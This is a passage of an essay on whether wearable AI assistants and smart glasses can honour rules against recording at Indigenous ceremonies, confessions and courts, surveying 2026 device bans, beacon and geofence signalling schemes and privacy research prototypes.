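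Parks Australia, the national parks agency, then asked Google to remove the images immediately. VICE's *People Were Using Google Maps to Climb Uluru* reports that the agency cited the wishes of the Anangu and the park's guidelines on film and photography. The images stayed up until the afternoon of 23 September 2020. On 25 September, The Jakarta Post's *Google removes street view virtual tour of Australia's Uluru* (2020) reported that Google had confirmed the removal and said it acted as soon as the agency raised the matter. Neither report mentions any condition or request for proof of harm. Google had taken no such pictures itself. It had made its own Street View of the park with the traditional owners, in accordance with Anangu law, and the NZ Herald noted that users could still follow the permitted path around the base.

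Recordings from ambient assistants would be harder to remove. Google could find the summit photographs because they were public, but an assistant's summary of a ceremony is stored in one wearer's app. The request to Google also came from a government agency, and the Anangu might have waited longer for an answer if they had written themselves. Deleting an image also doesn't change the fact that someone took it.

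Still, Google followed the Anangu's rule without deciding whether it was wise. Such voluntary compliance matters because, as Belarde-Lewis concedes, a tribe will struggle to assert its sovereignty over outsiders beyond its reservation. At an out-of-town festival, Isleta's order will probably bind an assistant only if the assistant's maker has chosen to honour it.

### Who speaks for the community

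Letting the community decide is difficult when its members disagree. At Zuni in 1879, the governor tolerated photography of ceremonies as a concession to the United States, from which he hoped to benefit later. Religious leaders thought he had overstepped his authority and was using their ceremonies for secular ends. Holman finds that over the following decades, the group responsible for each ceremony generally decided whether to allow photography. A photographer seeking the community's permission could therefore have received different answers from different people.

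The Zuni have since changed their minds on related questions. In the late 1980s the tribal council rejected the religious leaders' request to keep white visitors away from Shalako, but a later council agreed in 1995 to restrict non-Indians. Some Zunis disliked that decision because the ceremony includes prayers for the whole universe. The Pueblo was united, though, in opposing photography by visitors.

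Hopi opinion is more divided, at least online. Belarde-Lewis studied 52 YouTube videos of dances in the plazas of three Hopi villages, where photography is prohibited. Individuals had posted them without any community discussion that she could find. Some commenters were angry and wanted the Hopi authorities to stop the videos. Others were serving in the military or away at school, and were grateful to see home. Many people call these dances social, and Hopi dancers perform some of them at museums and parades, but other Pueblo people regard every dance as sacred. Belarde-Lewis was shocked when she found the videos, but she had lived away from Zuni for more than fifteen years herself, and the comments made her reconsider.

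She cares most about whether a community has deliberated over a decision or a single person has made it for everybody. She doesn't conclude that each member should decide alone. The advisers to the Map Art Project met for over a year to work out what to paint and what to leave out before they chose the artists. She recommends that communities appoint cultural advisers, hold wide discussions and make sure members know the outcome. Some people will still dissent, but they can take a decision back to the representatives who made it.

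A device maker could apply her answer by following the community's own procedure rather than choosing a convenient spokesman. This is fairly easy at Isleta, where the Governor issued the order under the Pueblo's constitution. It is harder among the Hopi, whose protocol may require consent from an individual, a family or clan, a village or the tribal government. A company with a signed agreement from the tribal government might therefore still lack the permission it needed.

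Deference also carries a risk for dissenters. The Hopi protocol reserves a right to prevent publication of unauthorised material that misrepresents or stereotypes the Hopi. This is understandable given the history, but officials anywhere could stretch such a clause to cover criticism of themselves. A device can defer to a community's authority over its ceremonies and still let a member record an argument with an official.

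### Churches, clubs and companies

Carroll and colleagues think their principles could help other groups that want control over data about them, including minorities and "distinctive communities". But the authority they claim for Indigenous peoples rests on self-determination, which most groups don't have. They also distinguish Indigenous nations from Indigenous clinics, charities and businesses, which hold no inherent sovereignty. If an Indigenous business can't claim this authority, an ordinary employer certainly can't.

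The Catholic Church is harder to classify. It has its own law and courts, and the Holy See conducts diplomacy as a sovereign, but the Church doesn't govern the hospital ward where a priest hears a confession. Religious freedom is a better reason to obey its rule against recording confessions. A religious community may decide how to conduct its own rites, and a penitent has come to take part in one. This reason wouldn't extend beyond the confession itself to a bishop's wish to keep recorders out of a meeting about an abusive priest.

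Groups with no sovereignty have refused cameras successfully. Holman mentions that around 1900 the performers of the Passion Play at Oberammergau, in Germany, repeatedly turned down large sums from people who wanted to film it. A club can ban recording as a condition of entry, since anyone who dislikes the rule can stay away. Employees can't leave so easily, and they may need a recording to prove that their workplace is dangerous. An employer that bans recording should therefore have to give reasons, even if a Pueblo should not have to.

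### Rules that would reveal a secret

To obey a community's rule, a device needs to know where and when the rule applies, which the community may not want to disclose. This is a small problem at Uluru, where visitors can already see the rocks, so a map that marks them reveals little. Parks Australia's *Information about film and photography at Uluṟu-Kata Tjuṯa National Park* explains that signs, visitor maps and the park's website identify the places where visitors should not take pictures. Publishing the rule hasn't prevented every dispute. The park's first media guidelines date from 1987, but the National Indigenous Times' *Tourists claim they were threatened with fines for snapping images* reports a recent dispute.

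At Zuni, publishing a list of shrines in use would defeat the purpose of leaving them off the maps. If a company drew a geofence around each one, anyone who obtained the file could find them. Dates can be sensitive too. Belarde-Lewis reports that Jemez Pueblo, which opened its village to the public only on feast days, had stopped publicising those days because too many people came. Other ceremonies have no timetable to publish. According to *Pueblo Etiquette*, a guide for visitors, natural events and the sequence of earlier rites usually determine when a ceremony begins.

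A community can avoid this by publishing a broader rule than it needs. The Hopi forbid all recording in and around their villages, so an outsider can't learn from the rule which building or which day is important. An assistant that followed such a rule would often stop recording when it didn't need to, and a visitor would lose its help even while asking for directions. People who would let the community decide think the Hopi are entitled to impose that inconvenience. For the Pueblos, *Pueblo Etiquette* recommends not bringing a phone, because tribal officials may confiscate it if they suspect that someone will use it to record.

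## The case for keeping the devices out

A device left outside can't record what happens inside, whatever its software does. Some courts, nightclubs and now the British Parliament don't allow smart glasses inside for this reason. In their view, no promise about software is good enough, so they don't consider how well the glasses recognise a courtroom or how quickly the maker deletes a recording.

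### The bans of 2026

New York's courts had long forbidden photography and audio recording anywhere in a courthouse. *Prohibition Against Smart Glasses in Court Facilities* (Barry, 2026), a one-page memo to the state's senior judges and clerks, extended the ban to the glasses themselves. Since 20 July, nobody may bring in eyewear or headwear with a camera, microphone, computer or other technology that lets the user record. The rule covers prescription frames and applies to court employees and lawyers as well as litigants, witnesses and their families. Anyone who arrives with such glasses must leave them with uniformed officers until they go home. According to Next Reality's *New York Smart Glasses Courthouse Ban*, the rule covers more than 1,240 courts and addresses an operational problem, since recording was already illegal but officers couldn't enforce the law against cameras that look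 like ordinary glasses.

Philadelphia's courts restricted smart glasses in March. The First Judicial District of Pennsylvania's *Smart Glasses Order* bars them, prescription or not, without the court's prior written permission. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly courts will ban all smart eyeglasses starting next week*, a court spokesman explains that the glasses are hard to detect in a courtroom and that the threat of recording can intimidate witnesses and jurors. People may still bring in phones and laptops, which can also record, if they switch them off and put them away.

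The British Parliament's ban on smart glasses starts on 7 December. According to The News International's *Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses face ban across UK Parliament estate* (2026), it also covers some headphones and pin badges with cameras, but not phones or current smartwatches, and Parliament may make exceptions for disability or medical care.

Private venues' rules on smart glasses vary more. BASEMENT, a techno club in Queens, tells anyone with smart glasses to leave, even if the glasses are in a bag, and may ban the person permanently, according to Hypebot's *More Music Venues Ban Smart Glasses to Protect Fan Privacy*. Radar, a Danish venue, only asks guests to put the glasses away. ATG, a British theatre company, asks people to take them off during shows. The London festival Body Movements banned them in August, and the pub chain Wetherspoons has complained of "surreptitious surveillance"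 of its staff and customers. Ars Technica's *As demand for Meta AI glasses explodes* (2026) reports that DEF CON, a convention for hackers, banned the glasses without exception.

National governments are mostly still considering what to do. The Express Tribune's *Countries weigh banning smart glasses over privacy concerns* (2026), a Reuters survey from November, reports that Australia may bar camera glasses from government workplaces. It adds that the Dutch privacy regulator, which can't impose a general ban, studied six types and advised people not to buy smart glasses. Britain is weighing limits on where people may use them and who may buy them, according to the Egyptian news site Vetogate.

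Norway's plan is the broadest. According to the Express Tribune's *Norway to propose temporary ban on AI glasses in some public places* (2026), the ban might cover schools, doctors' offices and swimming pools, as well as parks, beaches, museums and shopping centres. Private use would remain legal. The government said it would examine which devices to cover, from glasses with a camera and microphone to any body-worn technology that records or uses AI. In ABC News' *Privacy concerns put smart glasses under scrutiny as Norway seeks temporary ban* (2026), the responsible minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, says a temporary ban would give the authorities time to work this out and hold an informed debate. The ban would also slow the process that worried Lisa Austin, in which people get used to surveillance before anyone has decided whether to accept it.

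### Burning Man lets the glasses in

Burning Man, an annual gathering in the Nevada desert, regulates how people use their devices. Burning Man's *Consent* makes participants responsible for getting verbal consent before they record anyone's image or voice. The organisers updated their privacy guidelines in 2026 with AI glasses in mind and again required explicit consent, according to the OECD's *Burning Man 2026 Enacts Consent Rules Amid AI Glasses Privacy Concerns* (2026).

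This approach has advantages over a ban. Someone whose only glasses have a camera can still attend, and because the rule mentions voices, it also covers a pendant that only listens. But it is hard to enforce. A person who sees camera glasses across a campfire can't tell whether they are recording, or whether the wearer has asked everybody in view. Someone wearing an always-on assistant would have to ask at almost every encounter, or keep it off until they had asked. By contrast, staff at BASEMENT who find camera glasses in somebody's bag don't have to prove that they recorded anything.

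### What an officer can check at the door

An officer at the door of a court can check whether a visitor has brought smart glasses, but not whether the glasses will stop recording inside. If the court admitted any glasses whose maker guaranteed that they would, it would have to trust that the guarantee was true, that the software would recognise the building, that the owner hadn't modified the glasses, and that the latest update hadn't changed how they worked.

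Courts have some reason to distrust the recording light on Meta's glasses. Thairath Online reports that Meta released an update on 27 August 2026 that stops a recording if the wearer covers the light after starting it, so earlier versions apparently allowed this. Meta can also add features after the glasses are sold. In CTV News' *Norway to crack down on use of smart glasses*, Finn Lützow-Holm Myrstad of the Norwegian Consumer Council says that Meta has face recognition ready for its glasses and that its release is only a matter of time. A court that approved the glasses for what they do today would have to review them again whenever the software changed.

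A maker could answer these doubts by improving its software and opening it to inspection, but better software wouldn't make the devices less intimidating. In techyes' *Smart glasses in court meta mark zuckerberg*, a repost of a report by The Verge, Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project compares the glasses with a smartphone. He says no judge would let a spectator point a phone at the witness stand, "even with the camera app closed". A frightened witness can't see what the software is doing. A penitent who notices a lens on the priest's face may leave out the worst sin, even if the assistant shut down at the door. Intimidation seems to me the best reason for a ban, because even a device that never made a mistake could intimidate people.

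Banning the devices from a building also avoids some of the disputes that make rules against recording hard to apply. Nobody at the door has to decide whether an AI summary counts as a recording, and the community doesn't have to reveal which part of a ceremony is secret.

### The guest with one pair of glasses

The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical Christian organisation, describes a recent case in which a guest arrived at a church on a Sunday wearing Meta's Ray-Bans. The church didn't allow unauthorised photography, and a leader worried about children and people using the toilets, so he asked the guest to take the glasses off. The guest replied that they were his prescription glasses and he had no other pair with him.

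A visitor who is turned away could come back the next week, but a litigant may not have that option. The National Law Review's *AI Glasses Not a Good Look in New York Courthouses* (2026) warns that people without ordinary glasses won't be able to enter and take part in their own case. They could hand over their AI glasses, but then they might be unable to read the documents. Some blind people also rely on AI glasses to describe what is in front of them, which ordinary glasses can't do. Next Reality notes that New York's memo sets out no process for people who need the devices as an aid.

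Defenders of bans answer that people can bring a spare pair of glasses without a camera. New York's courthouse signs tell them to, and DEF CON reminded its attendees to pack "non-violating eyewear". This is reasonable for a lawyer who goes to court every week, but less so for a guest at a church whose policy he has never seen. Philadelphia's written permission and the British Parliament's exceptions work better for people who can't manage with a spare. However, each exception weakens the ban's main advantage, because once an officer has let somebody in with camera glasses, everyone inside has to trust that person and the software again.

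The Gospel Coalition recommends a narrower ban, covering the nursery, the children's area and the toilets that families use most. It also suggests that churches offer visitors who can't see well large print, a stream of the service they can enlarge on a tablet, or a volunteer to accompany them. A visitor could then keep his glasses on in the main hall. That is a sensible compromise for a church, where the worst risks are in a few rooms. It wouldn't work in a courtroom, where a witness, a jury and the public all sit within view of one another.

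### Glasses that look ordinary, and devices nobody looks for

Philadelphia's courts banned the glasses partly because staff can't easily spot them, but they are just as hard to spot at the entrance. The Inquirer found it unclear whether the courts would add any screening. Next Reality asks how New York's officers will identify the glasses and what will happen when a visitor disputes their judgement. Meta and its partners reportedly sold seven million pairs in 2025, so officers can't treat them as rare.

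A defender of a ban can reply that the door is still the best place to look, because courts already screen visitors and an officer there can examine a pair of frames closely, once, instead of watching a whole gallery through a trial. A ban can also be useful without catching everyone, because most honest people will comply if they know about it. In February, members of Meta's team wore the company's glasses to a trial in Los Angeles, where the judge ordered them to take the glasses off and threatened to hold anyone who had recorded in contempt. *The Verge* (2026) quotes Alan Butler, director of the privacy group EPIC, who expects most judges would respond as strongly, though they can do so only if someone notices the glasses.

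The reply is much weaker for places without a checkpoint, such as pubs and Norway's parks and beaches. In a park or on a beach, a police officer would have to spot the glasses in a crowd. If Norway also allows the glasses to be used when nobody risks being filmed without consent, the officer would have to judge what the wearer was doing, which a ban was supposed to make unnecessary.

Most of these bans also focus on cameras worn on the face, whereas many ambient assistants only listen.

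| Place | Camera glasses | Watch or pendant that only listens | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York courts | Officers keep them until the visitor leaves | The memo doesn't cover it, though recording is illegal | The memo doesn't cover it, though recording is illegal |
| Philadelphia courts | Barred without written permission | The glasses order doesn't cover it | Allowed if off and put away |
| British Parliament | Barred, with possible exceptions | Current smartwatches allowed; reports differ on other audio devices | Allowed |
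| Burning Man | Allowed; recording needs consent | Allowed; recording needs consent | Allowed; recording needs consent |

The people who wrote these rules were responding to the device they had seen in the news, so a visitor to a New York court could surrender her glasses and still walk in with a Bee Frontier clipped to her collar. At Westminster, smartwatches are exempt, presumably because they have no camera, but a visitor's Apple Watch could summarise a conversation in a corridor.

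Places that ban some devices could extend their bans to others. The U.S. District Court for the District of Puerto Rico's *Notice from the Clerk 26-04* (2026) announces a revised device policy that deals with smart watches as well as glasses, and the bishop of Springfield asks people to leave phones, watches and glasses outside the confessional. A rule as broad as the bishop's is easy to follow during a ten-minute confession. It would be much harder for a court employee who works in the building all day, and almost impossible at a hospital bedside, where the patient may need the devices. At Isleta, where the order forbids recording but not the devices themselves, a device ban would require the Pueblo's own members to leave their watches at home during a dance.

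### An assistant that gets in anyway

Some visitors will still bring assistants inside, perhaps because they read "no smart glasses" and didn't think of their watches. An assistant can comply with a rule against recording by stopping, but its software can't fully comply with a ban on the device itself while the device is in the building.

The assistant should then tell the wearer about the ban and switch itself off. Philadelphia's rule for phones is a good model because it requires people to turn them off as well as put them away. Pausing the transcript while the microphone keeps listening for speech wouldn't be enough. The assistant also shouldn't listen for the end of the hearing, so the wearer would have to switch it back on outside. It should tell her clearly that the court wants the device handed in, because a notice that only said "recording paused" might make her think she didn't need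 to do anything else.

A ban on devices is in one respect easier for an assistant to follow than a rule about confessions or ceremonies, because the assistant only has to recognise the building, not what people are doing inside it. But New York's courts use printed signs at the entrance to announce their ban, and by the time an assistant in a pair of smart glasses could read one, the wearer has already brought them to court. If the assistant saw the hearing in her calendar and warned her that morning, she would have time to find her ordinary glasses.

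## Can a place tell a device not to record?

A calendar can warn a litigant about a court hearing, but few people make a calendar entry for a dance they come across while travelling, so the rule has to reach the Isleta visitor's device some other way. Engineers have proposed that places, or the people in them, should declare their rules in a form that devices can read. The assistant would then only have to receive a message and act on it, without having to understand ceremonies or sacraments to infer the rule for itself.

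### Five ways to declare a rule

The cheapest option is a *printed sign*. The glasses photograph their surroundings, and software searches each frame for a known symbol or a QR code (a square barcode). The code contains either the rule or an address where the device can fetch it. Isleta already posts notices, so it would only have to add a code to them. But a watch or pendant without a camera can't read a sign, and glasses have to photograph a place before they can detect that recording is banned there.

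A *radio beacon* avoids both problems. A small battery-powered transmitter repeats a short code over Bluetooth, and any device within about 50 metres can pick it up and switch off its camera and microphone. The radio receiver captures no sound or images, so a device could obey even a rule against sensing if the code arrived early enough.

A *geofence* is a boundary on a map, so it needs no equipment at the place. The device works out its position from satellites and nearby Wi-Fi networks, and stops recording when that position is inside the boundary. The people in China who rated geofences so highly were judging only the idea. In practice, a phone's satellite position is typically accurate to about five metres under an open sky and less accurate indoors, and Wang and colleagues note that GPS can't distinguish between floors of a building.

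A *public register* could supply the boundaries. Each community would enter the area, the times, the forbidden acts and the responsible authority, and every maker's software would use the same list. It would be better for a watch to download the entries for a whole region and compare them with its position on the device, because sending its position to the register would reveal the wearer's location to the register's operator.

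Finally, *people can broadcast their recording preferences from their phones*. A camera that receives a bystander's refusal blurs that person if it can match the phone to the right face.

### What the early systems measured

Researchers built versions of these ideas in the years after Google Glass, an early pair of camera glasses, alarmed the public. *PlaceAvoider* (Templeman, Korayem and colleagues, 2014) describes software that recognises rooms where the owner doesn't want photos taken. The owner first photographs each room. The software stores the room's distinctive details and its general colours and textures, then compares new photos with them. It also uses the order of the photos, since people don't usually jump between rooms from one moment to the next.

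The researchers tested the system in three homes and two workplaces, using a phone on a lanyard that took a picture about every three seconds. On average, it identified the right room for 89.8% of photos when it could use the whole sequence, and 82.6% when it could use only earlier photos, as a device would have to when deciding on the spot. Processing each photo took a server about 18 seconds, or 1.5 seconds with a simpler version. The system suits a professor who wants no pictures of her office, but it wouldn't work for a kiva because someone would have to photograph the kiva first.

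Roesner, Molnar and colleagues (2016), in *World-Driven Access Control for Continuous Sensing*, let the surroundings state the rule. Their design works like this:

1. The device picks up a code from a sign, a beacon or some other signal.
2. It sends the code to a lookup server and downloads a "passport", a file that contains the rule and a description of the place or object it covers.
3. It checks that a trusted authority has signed the passport and that the description fits what the sensors detect.
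4. A module in the operating system then blocks or edits the camera feed before any app receives it.
5. The rule lapses when the signal goes out of range, at a set time, or when the device finds a second marker that ends it.

Fetching and installing a passport took about a quarter of a second. The prototype left out the signatures, which the researchers regarded as a solved problem. They recorded one run of each situation with a camera attached to a laptop and measured how closely the actual blocking matched the intended blocking.

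| Situation | Signal | Blocking began | Blocking ended | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom | QR codes at the door | On time | On time | None |
| Bathroom | Bluetooth beacon | 2.1 seconds early | 7.8 seconds late | None |
| Bathroom | Audible tone | On time | On time | Missed 81 of 1,946 frames |
| Office building | Name of the Wi-Fi network | 1.4 seconds late | On time | Missed 171 of 2,823 frames and blocked 417 needlessly |
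| Commute | Satellite position | 14.2 seconds late | 4.1 seconds late | None |

The commute test hid the user's location from apps and didn't involve a camera, but a geofence for recording would rely on the same kind of position data. A person walks about 20 metres in 14 seconds, far enough to enter a plaza. The QR code did well only because everyone who enters a bathroom passes close to the door. When a person wore the code, the camera moved toward them down a hall for 13.5 seconds before blocking began. The beacon's errors are the least harmful for a restricted setting, since it caused a few seconds of needless stopping but no missed stops.

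This design protects people from apps, but they still have to trust the company that makes the operating system. Siri Recap is Apple's own feature, so Apple would have to apply the rule to itself.

*I-Pic* (Aditya, Sen and colleagues, 2016) started from the wishes of individual bystanders, whose phones broadcast an encrypted preference over Bluetooth. After someone took a photo, the camera's software compared the faces in it with those of registered people nearby, using cryptography that revealed a person's preference only if that person was in the picture. The software blurred any face it couldn't match. In a test on 687 faces, the system violated the preferences assigned to 14% of them, mainly because it hadn't detected the face.

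Aditya and colleagues concluded from a survey of 227 people that preferences vary too much for a venue to set one rule for everybody. That is a good argument about parties and restaurants, but a Pueblo's order not to record doesn't depend on what individual dancers prefer. They also rejected a simpler design in which a camera obeys the strictest preference it receives, whoever is in the picture. That design is right for a ceremony that nobody may record, and it doesn't require the camera to match faces.

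*Cardea* (Shu, Zheng and Hui, 2016) let people store a profile of the places, kinds of scene and company in which they wanted their faces hidden. One scene type, "Religion", covered churches and temples. A bystander who noticed the camera could override the profile with an open palm for no or a victory sign for yes. The system was 86% accurate overall, but people had to upload their facial features to a server. Like I-Pic, it could blur every face in a video of a Pueblo dance and still leave a recording of the dance.

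### Prototypes since then

Newer work has made the bystander's signal more reliable. *BLINDSPOT* (Al Aaraj and Markopoulou, 2025) tested three ways for a bystander to ask a phone camera to blur their face. A hand swipe works in about a fifth of a second but only within three metres. A blinking LED reaches ten metres, though its success rate at that distance fell from 85% in normal indoor light to 65% in bright light (1,000 lux). Direct sun is many times brighter, so a plaza at noon would probably be harder still. A tag that uses ultra-wideband, a radio technology that measures distance and direction precisely, takes about two seconds and succeeded in 85–100% of trials, depending on conditions.

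The software checks that the signal comes from where the face is, to stop one person signalling on another's behalf. With the tag, for example, the measured distance must agree with the size of the face in the image to within 10%. No such check exists for a whole ceremony because there is no face to compare.

*VisGuardian* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives more control to the wearer. The glasses cover sensitive objects such as documents and screens by default. When the wearer selects one, she can hide or reveal everything of the same type, everything equally sensitive or everything nearby. In a study with 24 participants, this group-based control was faster than adjusting a slider or choosing objects one by one. The filter adds 14 milliseconds of delay and uses an extra 1.7% of battery an hour, so it is now practical for devices to filter images without a server. However, the wearer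 decides what to hide, and the aim is to protect her own belongings from intrusive apps. Zhang and colleagues considered physical markers impractical at home because people would have to tag too many things, some of which move.

### Drones and no-fly zones

Consumer drones have used geofences for years. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market, began building no-fly zones into its software in 2013. The drone compared its satellite position with a stored map and would not take off near an airport or fly into a no-fly zone. When one of its drones crashed on the White House lawn in January 2015, DJI announced within days that an update would stop its drones from flying in central Washington. Pilots with a good reason to fly could apply to unlock a zone.

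In January 2025 DJI replaced most of these blocks in the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss. It had already done so in much of Europe. DJI argued that operators are responsible for their own flights, and that waiting for an unlock had delayed legitimate work, including emergency response. Brendan Schulman, a former head of policy at DJI, objected that geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. But the Federal Aviation Administration had never required manufacturers to geofence their drones, so DJI was free to stop.

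Drones were an easy case for geofencing because aviation authorities publish exact maps, the restricted zones are often kilometres across, and airport locations aren't secret. A five-metre error hardly matters at an airport, but on a village plaza it could stop an assistant from working in a house at the edge. More importantly, a company can remove a voluntary block whenever it wants. A Pueblo that relied on Meta or Apple to honour its boundary could lose that protection in a software update, and it would have no regulator like an aviation authority to enforce the rule instead.

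### Ovens that keep the Sabbath

Appliance makers have built a religious rule into their products. Orthodox Jews don't light fires on the Sabbath, and they generally extend this to operating electrical devices. An ordinary refrigerator turns on a light when someone opens the door, and many ovens switch themselves off after 12 hours, which is a problem for a family keeping food warm for Saturday lunch. Since the late 1990s, manufacturers have worked with Star-K, a kosher certification agency in Baltimore, on a setting called Sabbath mode. It typically turns off the lights, displays and tones, and lets the oven stay on past the 12-hour limit.

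People with religious authority told the engineers which functions to disable and checked the result, so the engineers didn't need to decide whether the Sabbath rules were reasonable, or even understand them fully. Supporters of community authority want something close to this from the makers of AI assistants. Rabbis disagree about some of the features, but a family can follow its own rabbi, so the manufacturer doesn't have to settle the argument.

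An oven's Sabbath mode is easier to sell than a recording ban because the customer wants it. The household knows when the Sabbath begins and turns the mode on, so the oven doesn't have to detect anything. A similar "confession mode" would suit a Catholic who wears a smartwatch all day and wants one command to keep it off until he leaves the church. It wouldn't help a tourist who has never heard of a local rule against recording, or the dancer the tourist is recording.

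### A dance that moves

Isleta's order applies wherever the ceremony goes. Software could read the order on the Pueblo's website, and a device maker could enter it in a register today, but the entry would lack the facts a device most needs, which are when and where the next dance is. The Pueblo could add those each time, but it may not know the hour in advance or want to publish it. It could announce the dance by text message on the day, but its texts only reach people who have signed up, and a visitor probably hasn't.

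A portable beacon fits the order best. Someone from the Pueblo could switch it on when a dance begins, switch it off at the end, and take it to a festival in another city. Devices wouldn't stop recording needlessly on ordinary weekdays. The beacon would also reveal little, since most people close enough to receive the code could see the dance anyway, and the message need not give a reason for forbidding recording.

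That makes it safer than a map. Roesner and colleagues acknowledge that a detailed description in a passport gives information to everyone who receives it, and they suggest encrypting the description so that only trusted software can read it. But millions of watches would need to read it, and one person who extracted the contents could publish them. A beacon left running at a shrine would reveal the shrine's location, as a mark on a map would, because anyone could walk around with a receiver and note where the signal was strongest. The Pueblo would do better to use beacons only at events that outsiders can already see, and to rely on a broad ban elsewhere.

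The Bluetooth beacon won't reach a photographer with a long lens across the valley, and it may not reach a drone. If its battery dies, the devices around it will allow recording by default. Roesner and colleagues chose that default because otherwise every object in the world would need a permit. The Pueblo would therefore still need its notices and someone to watch the crowd.

### A confession on a park bench

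Suppose a man sees his parish priest in a city park and asks him to hear his confession. The city has no rule about recording there, and a geofence around the church doesn't cover the park. A register can include a rule against recording confessions anywhere, but the watch can't use it to detect that one has just begun.

The priest could carry a beacon, but one with a range of 50 metres would also stop strangers' assistants across the lawn, perhaps including one that provides a deaf woman's captions. An ultra-wideband tag would be better because a device could measure its distance from the tag and obey only within two or three metres. The delay of about two seconds would matter little if the priest switched the tag on before the man began his confession. The tag's message should again give no reason, since a signal labelled "confession" would reveal to others in the park what the two men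 were doing.

This could work, but it depends on the priest remembering the tag, and a priest who remembers could ask the man to take off his watch. The tag is better than asking only for devices that neither of them has thought of. Cardea's open palm gesture would be no better, because the priest extends his hand over the penitent when he gives absolution, and by then the man has already confessed.

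### False signals

In 2021 a sheriff's deputy in Alameda County, California, realized that activists were filming him and played a Taylor Swift song on his phone. He said this would keep the video off YouTube, whose software looks for copyrighted music. The video went up anyway and became popular. But the deputy had recognized that officials could use an automatic rule made for another purpose to suppress recordings of themselves. A beacon that switched cameras off would have been a much more effective way to do this.

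Roesner and colleagues anticipated three attacks: forging a signal, moving a genuine one to another place, and removing one. To prevent forgery, they propose an authority that checks who owns a place before signing its passport. The signed description can include the place's coordinates, so that a code copied from a locker room won't work on a street corner. The owner can also install a monitor that raises an alarm if the signal disappears.

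Fixed coordinates guard against someone moving a signal, but Isleta's beacon has to travel with the ceremony. Without them, an officer who copied the beacon's code could use it anywhere. The Pueblo could limit this by issuing a new code for each dance, valid only for a few hours at one address. The ownership check would also have to change, because the Pueblo doesn't own the festival ground in the other city. The authority would have to confirm that the Pueblo has the right to make rules about its own dances, which is harder than confirming who owns a building.

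A signature can't stop a genuine authority from abusing its power. A police department could register its own station, and a mayor could register the steps of city hall on the day of a protest. Whoever runs the register would have to refuse some real owners, and should publish every entry that doesn't reveal a secret so that journalists can challenge it. Roesner and colleagues add another safeguard by letting users override any signal, if necessary after confirming that they mean to. A witness to an arrest needs that option, but a tourist at Isleta would have it too, so the Pueblo would have to rely on the tourist's good will.

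### Who would have to agree

Al Aaraj and Markopoulou call the lack of a standard way for devices to find and read such signals "a significant hurdle". If each company invented its own beacon, a Pueblo would need one for Apple's watches, another for Meta's glasses and a third for Amazon's bands. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 representative hardware platforms for glasses and related headsets alone.

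Operating system makers matter most because their software controls the camera and microphone. Apple and Google have cooperated on a similar standard for Bluetooth trackers. Since May 2024, iPhones and Android phones have warned people when an unknown tracker from any participating company seems to be travelling with them. This protects people who didn't buy the device, as a recording standard would. But reports of stalking had embarrassed the companies, and the warnings took nothing away from honest customers, whereas a no-recording signal would sometimes switch off a feature they had paid for. One participant in Wang and colleagues' study described products with such restrictions as "deliberately crippled".

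Pueblos, churches and courts would have to help write the message. A standard that distinguished only between "recording" and "not recording" would repeat the confusion over Siri Recap, so the message should specify whether the rule forbids sensing, transcripts, summaries or only sharing. The communities would also have to agree on who signs the codes. A company is a poor choice, and so is a state government, because states and tribes are often in dispute. Each kind of authority could vouch for its own members, with tribal organisations confirming Pueblos and dioceses confirming parishes, though this would be slow to set up.

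Microsoft owns a US patent on the approach, *World-driven access control* (Kohno, Molnar and colleagues, 2016). Anyone drafting a standard would have to check what the patent covers and, if necessary, ask Microsoft for a licence.

Even a complete standard would bind only the makers that adopted it. All these systems assume a cooperative user with a compliant device, and Aditya and colleagues describe theirs as a courtesy. A voluntary system would be enough for the visitor who missed the notices if the maker of her watch had adopted the standard. To cover other visitors, a legislature would have to require every recorder on sale to obey the signal. Aviation regulators in the United States never imposed a comparable requirement on DJI.

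## Can a model recognise a restricted setting for itself?

Until makers adopt a common signal, an assistant that arrives at a ceremony has to work out the rule from what it can see and hear. But it must watch and listen to learn that it shouldn't. At Isleta, a photograph that glasses take to check whether photography is allowed still counts as a photograph. Engineers have several ways to reduce this problem, but none eliminates it.

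### Sensing as little as possible

The most reliable option is for the assistant to start switched off, as Meta's current glasses do. An all-day assistant can't always do this without giving up its main selling point, but it could start switched off in places the wearer has never visited. The visitor to Isleta would then have to turn it on deliberately, which might make her consider whether she should.

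*Location and calendar cues* involve no sound or images. A watch can detect that its wearer is in a parish church at the hour the parish advertises for confessions. If the motion sensor also suggests that the wearer has just knelt down, there are fairly good grounds to suspect that the wearer is at confession.

A motion sensor can also control when the microphone turns on. *AnomaSense* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a design for wrist devices that keeps the microphone off until the wearer's wrist moves in a way likely to make a sound, such as setting down a mug. The device then listens for at most one second and blanks out part of what it hears. Wang and Zhang recorded 15 people doing 20 activities and worked out afterwards what the system would have picked up. Motion alone identified the activity 79% of the time. Adding a tenth of a second of sound raised this to 86%, and a full second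 raised it to 97%. An assistant could use such brief samples to check its surroundings before taking notes, although Wang and Zhang acknowledge that one second can contain a word or two. The motion trigger wouldn't work for a ceremony, because the wearer's wrist movements don't predict sounds that other people make, such as drumming.

Other systems deliberately reduce the quality of what they capture. SAMoSA, which Wang and Zhang discuss, samples sound only 1,000 times a second, which makes speech largely unintelligible. A drumbeat would still come through quite well because much of its energy is at low frequencies. But a confession and a couple's conversation about their mortgage would both sound like two people murmuring.

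A short buffer limits how much footage a device keeps, but a model can infer a lot from that footage before the device erases it. In *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 508 everyday videos from 58 people in China and found that AI models inferred personal attributes from them more accurately than human evaluators did. A device that checks its surroundings this way should therefore erase the model's inferences along with the footage and keep only the decision to record or stop.

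### What fits on a pair of glasses

Running the check on the device would at least keep strangers' images off a company's servers. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* that some glasses already have a low-power chip that detects wake words and movement while the main processor sleeps. But they find that large models that handle images and language still need more computing power than glasses have.

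In *SAGE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the difficulty on a real pair of smart glasses, the Mentra Live. Their software converts each image into a compact code on the glasses and sends only the code to another device, where a language model answers questions about the scene. The conversion took 9.7 seconds per image, down from 16 seconds with an earlier method. Meta's super-sensing prototype takes a photo every few seconds, so a check this slow would soon fall behind. The code also leaked private details, which appeared in about 11% of the receiving model's answers when the researchers asked for them.

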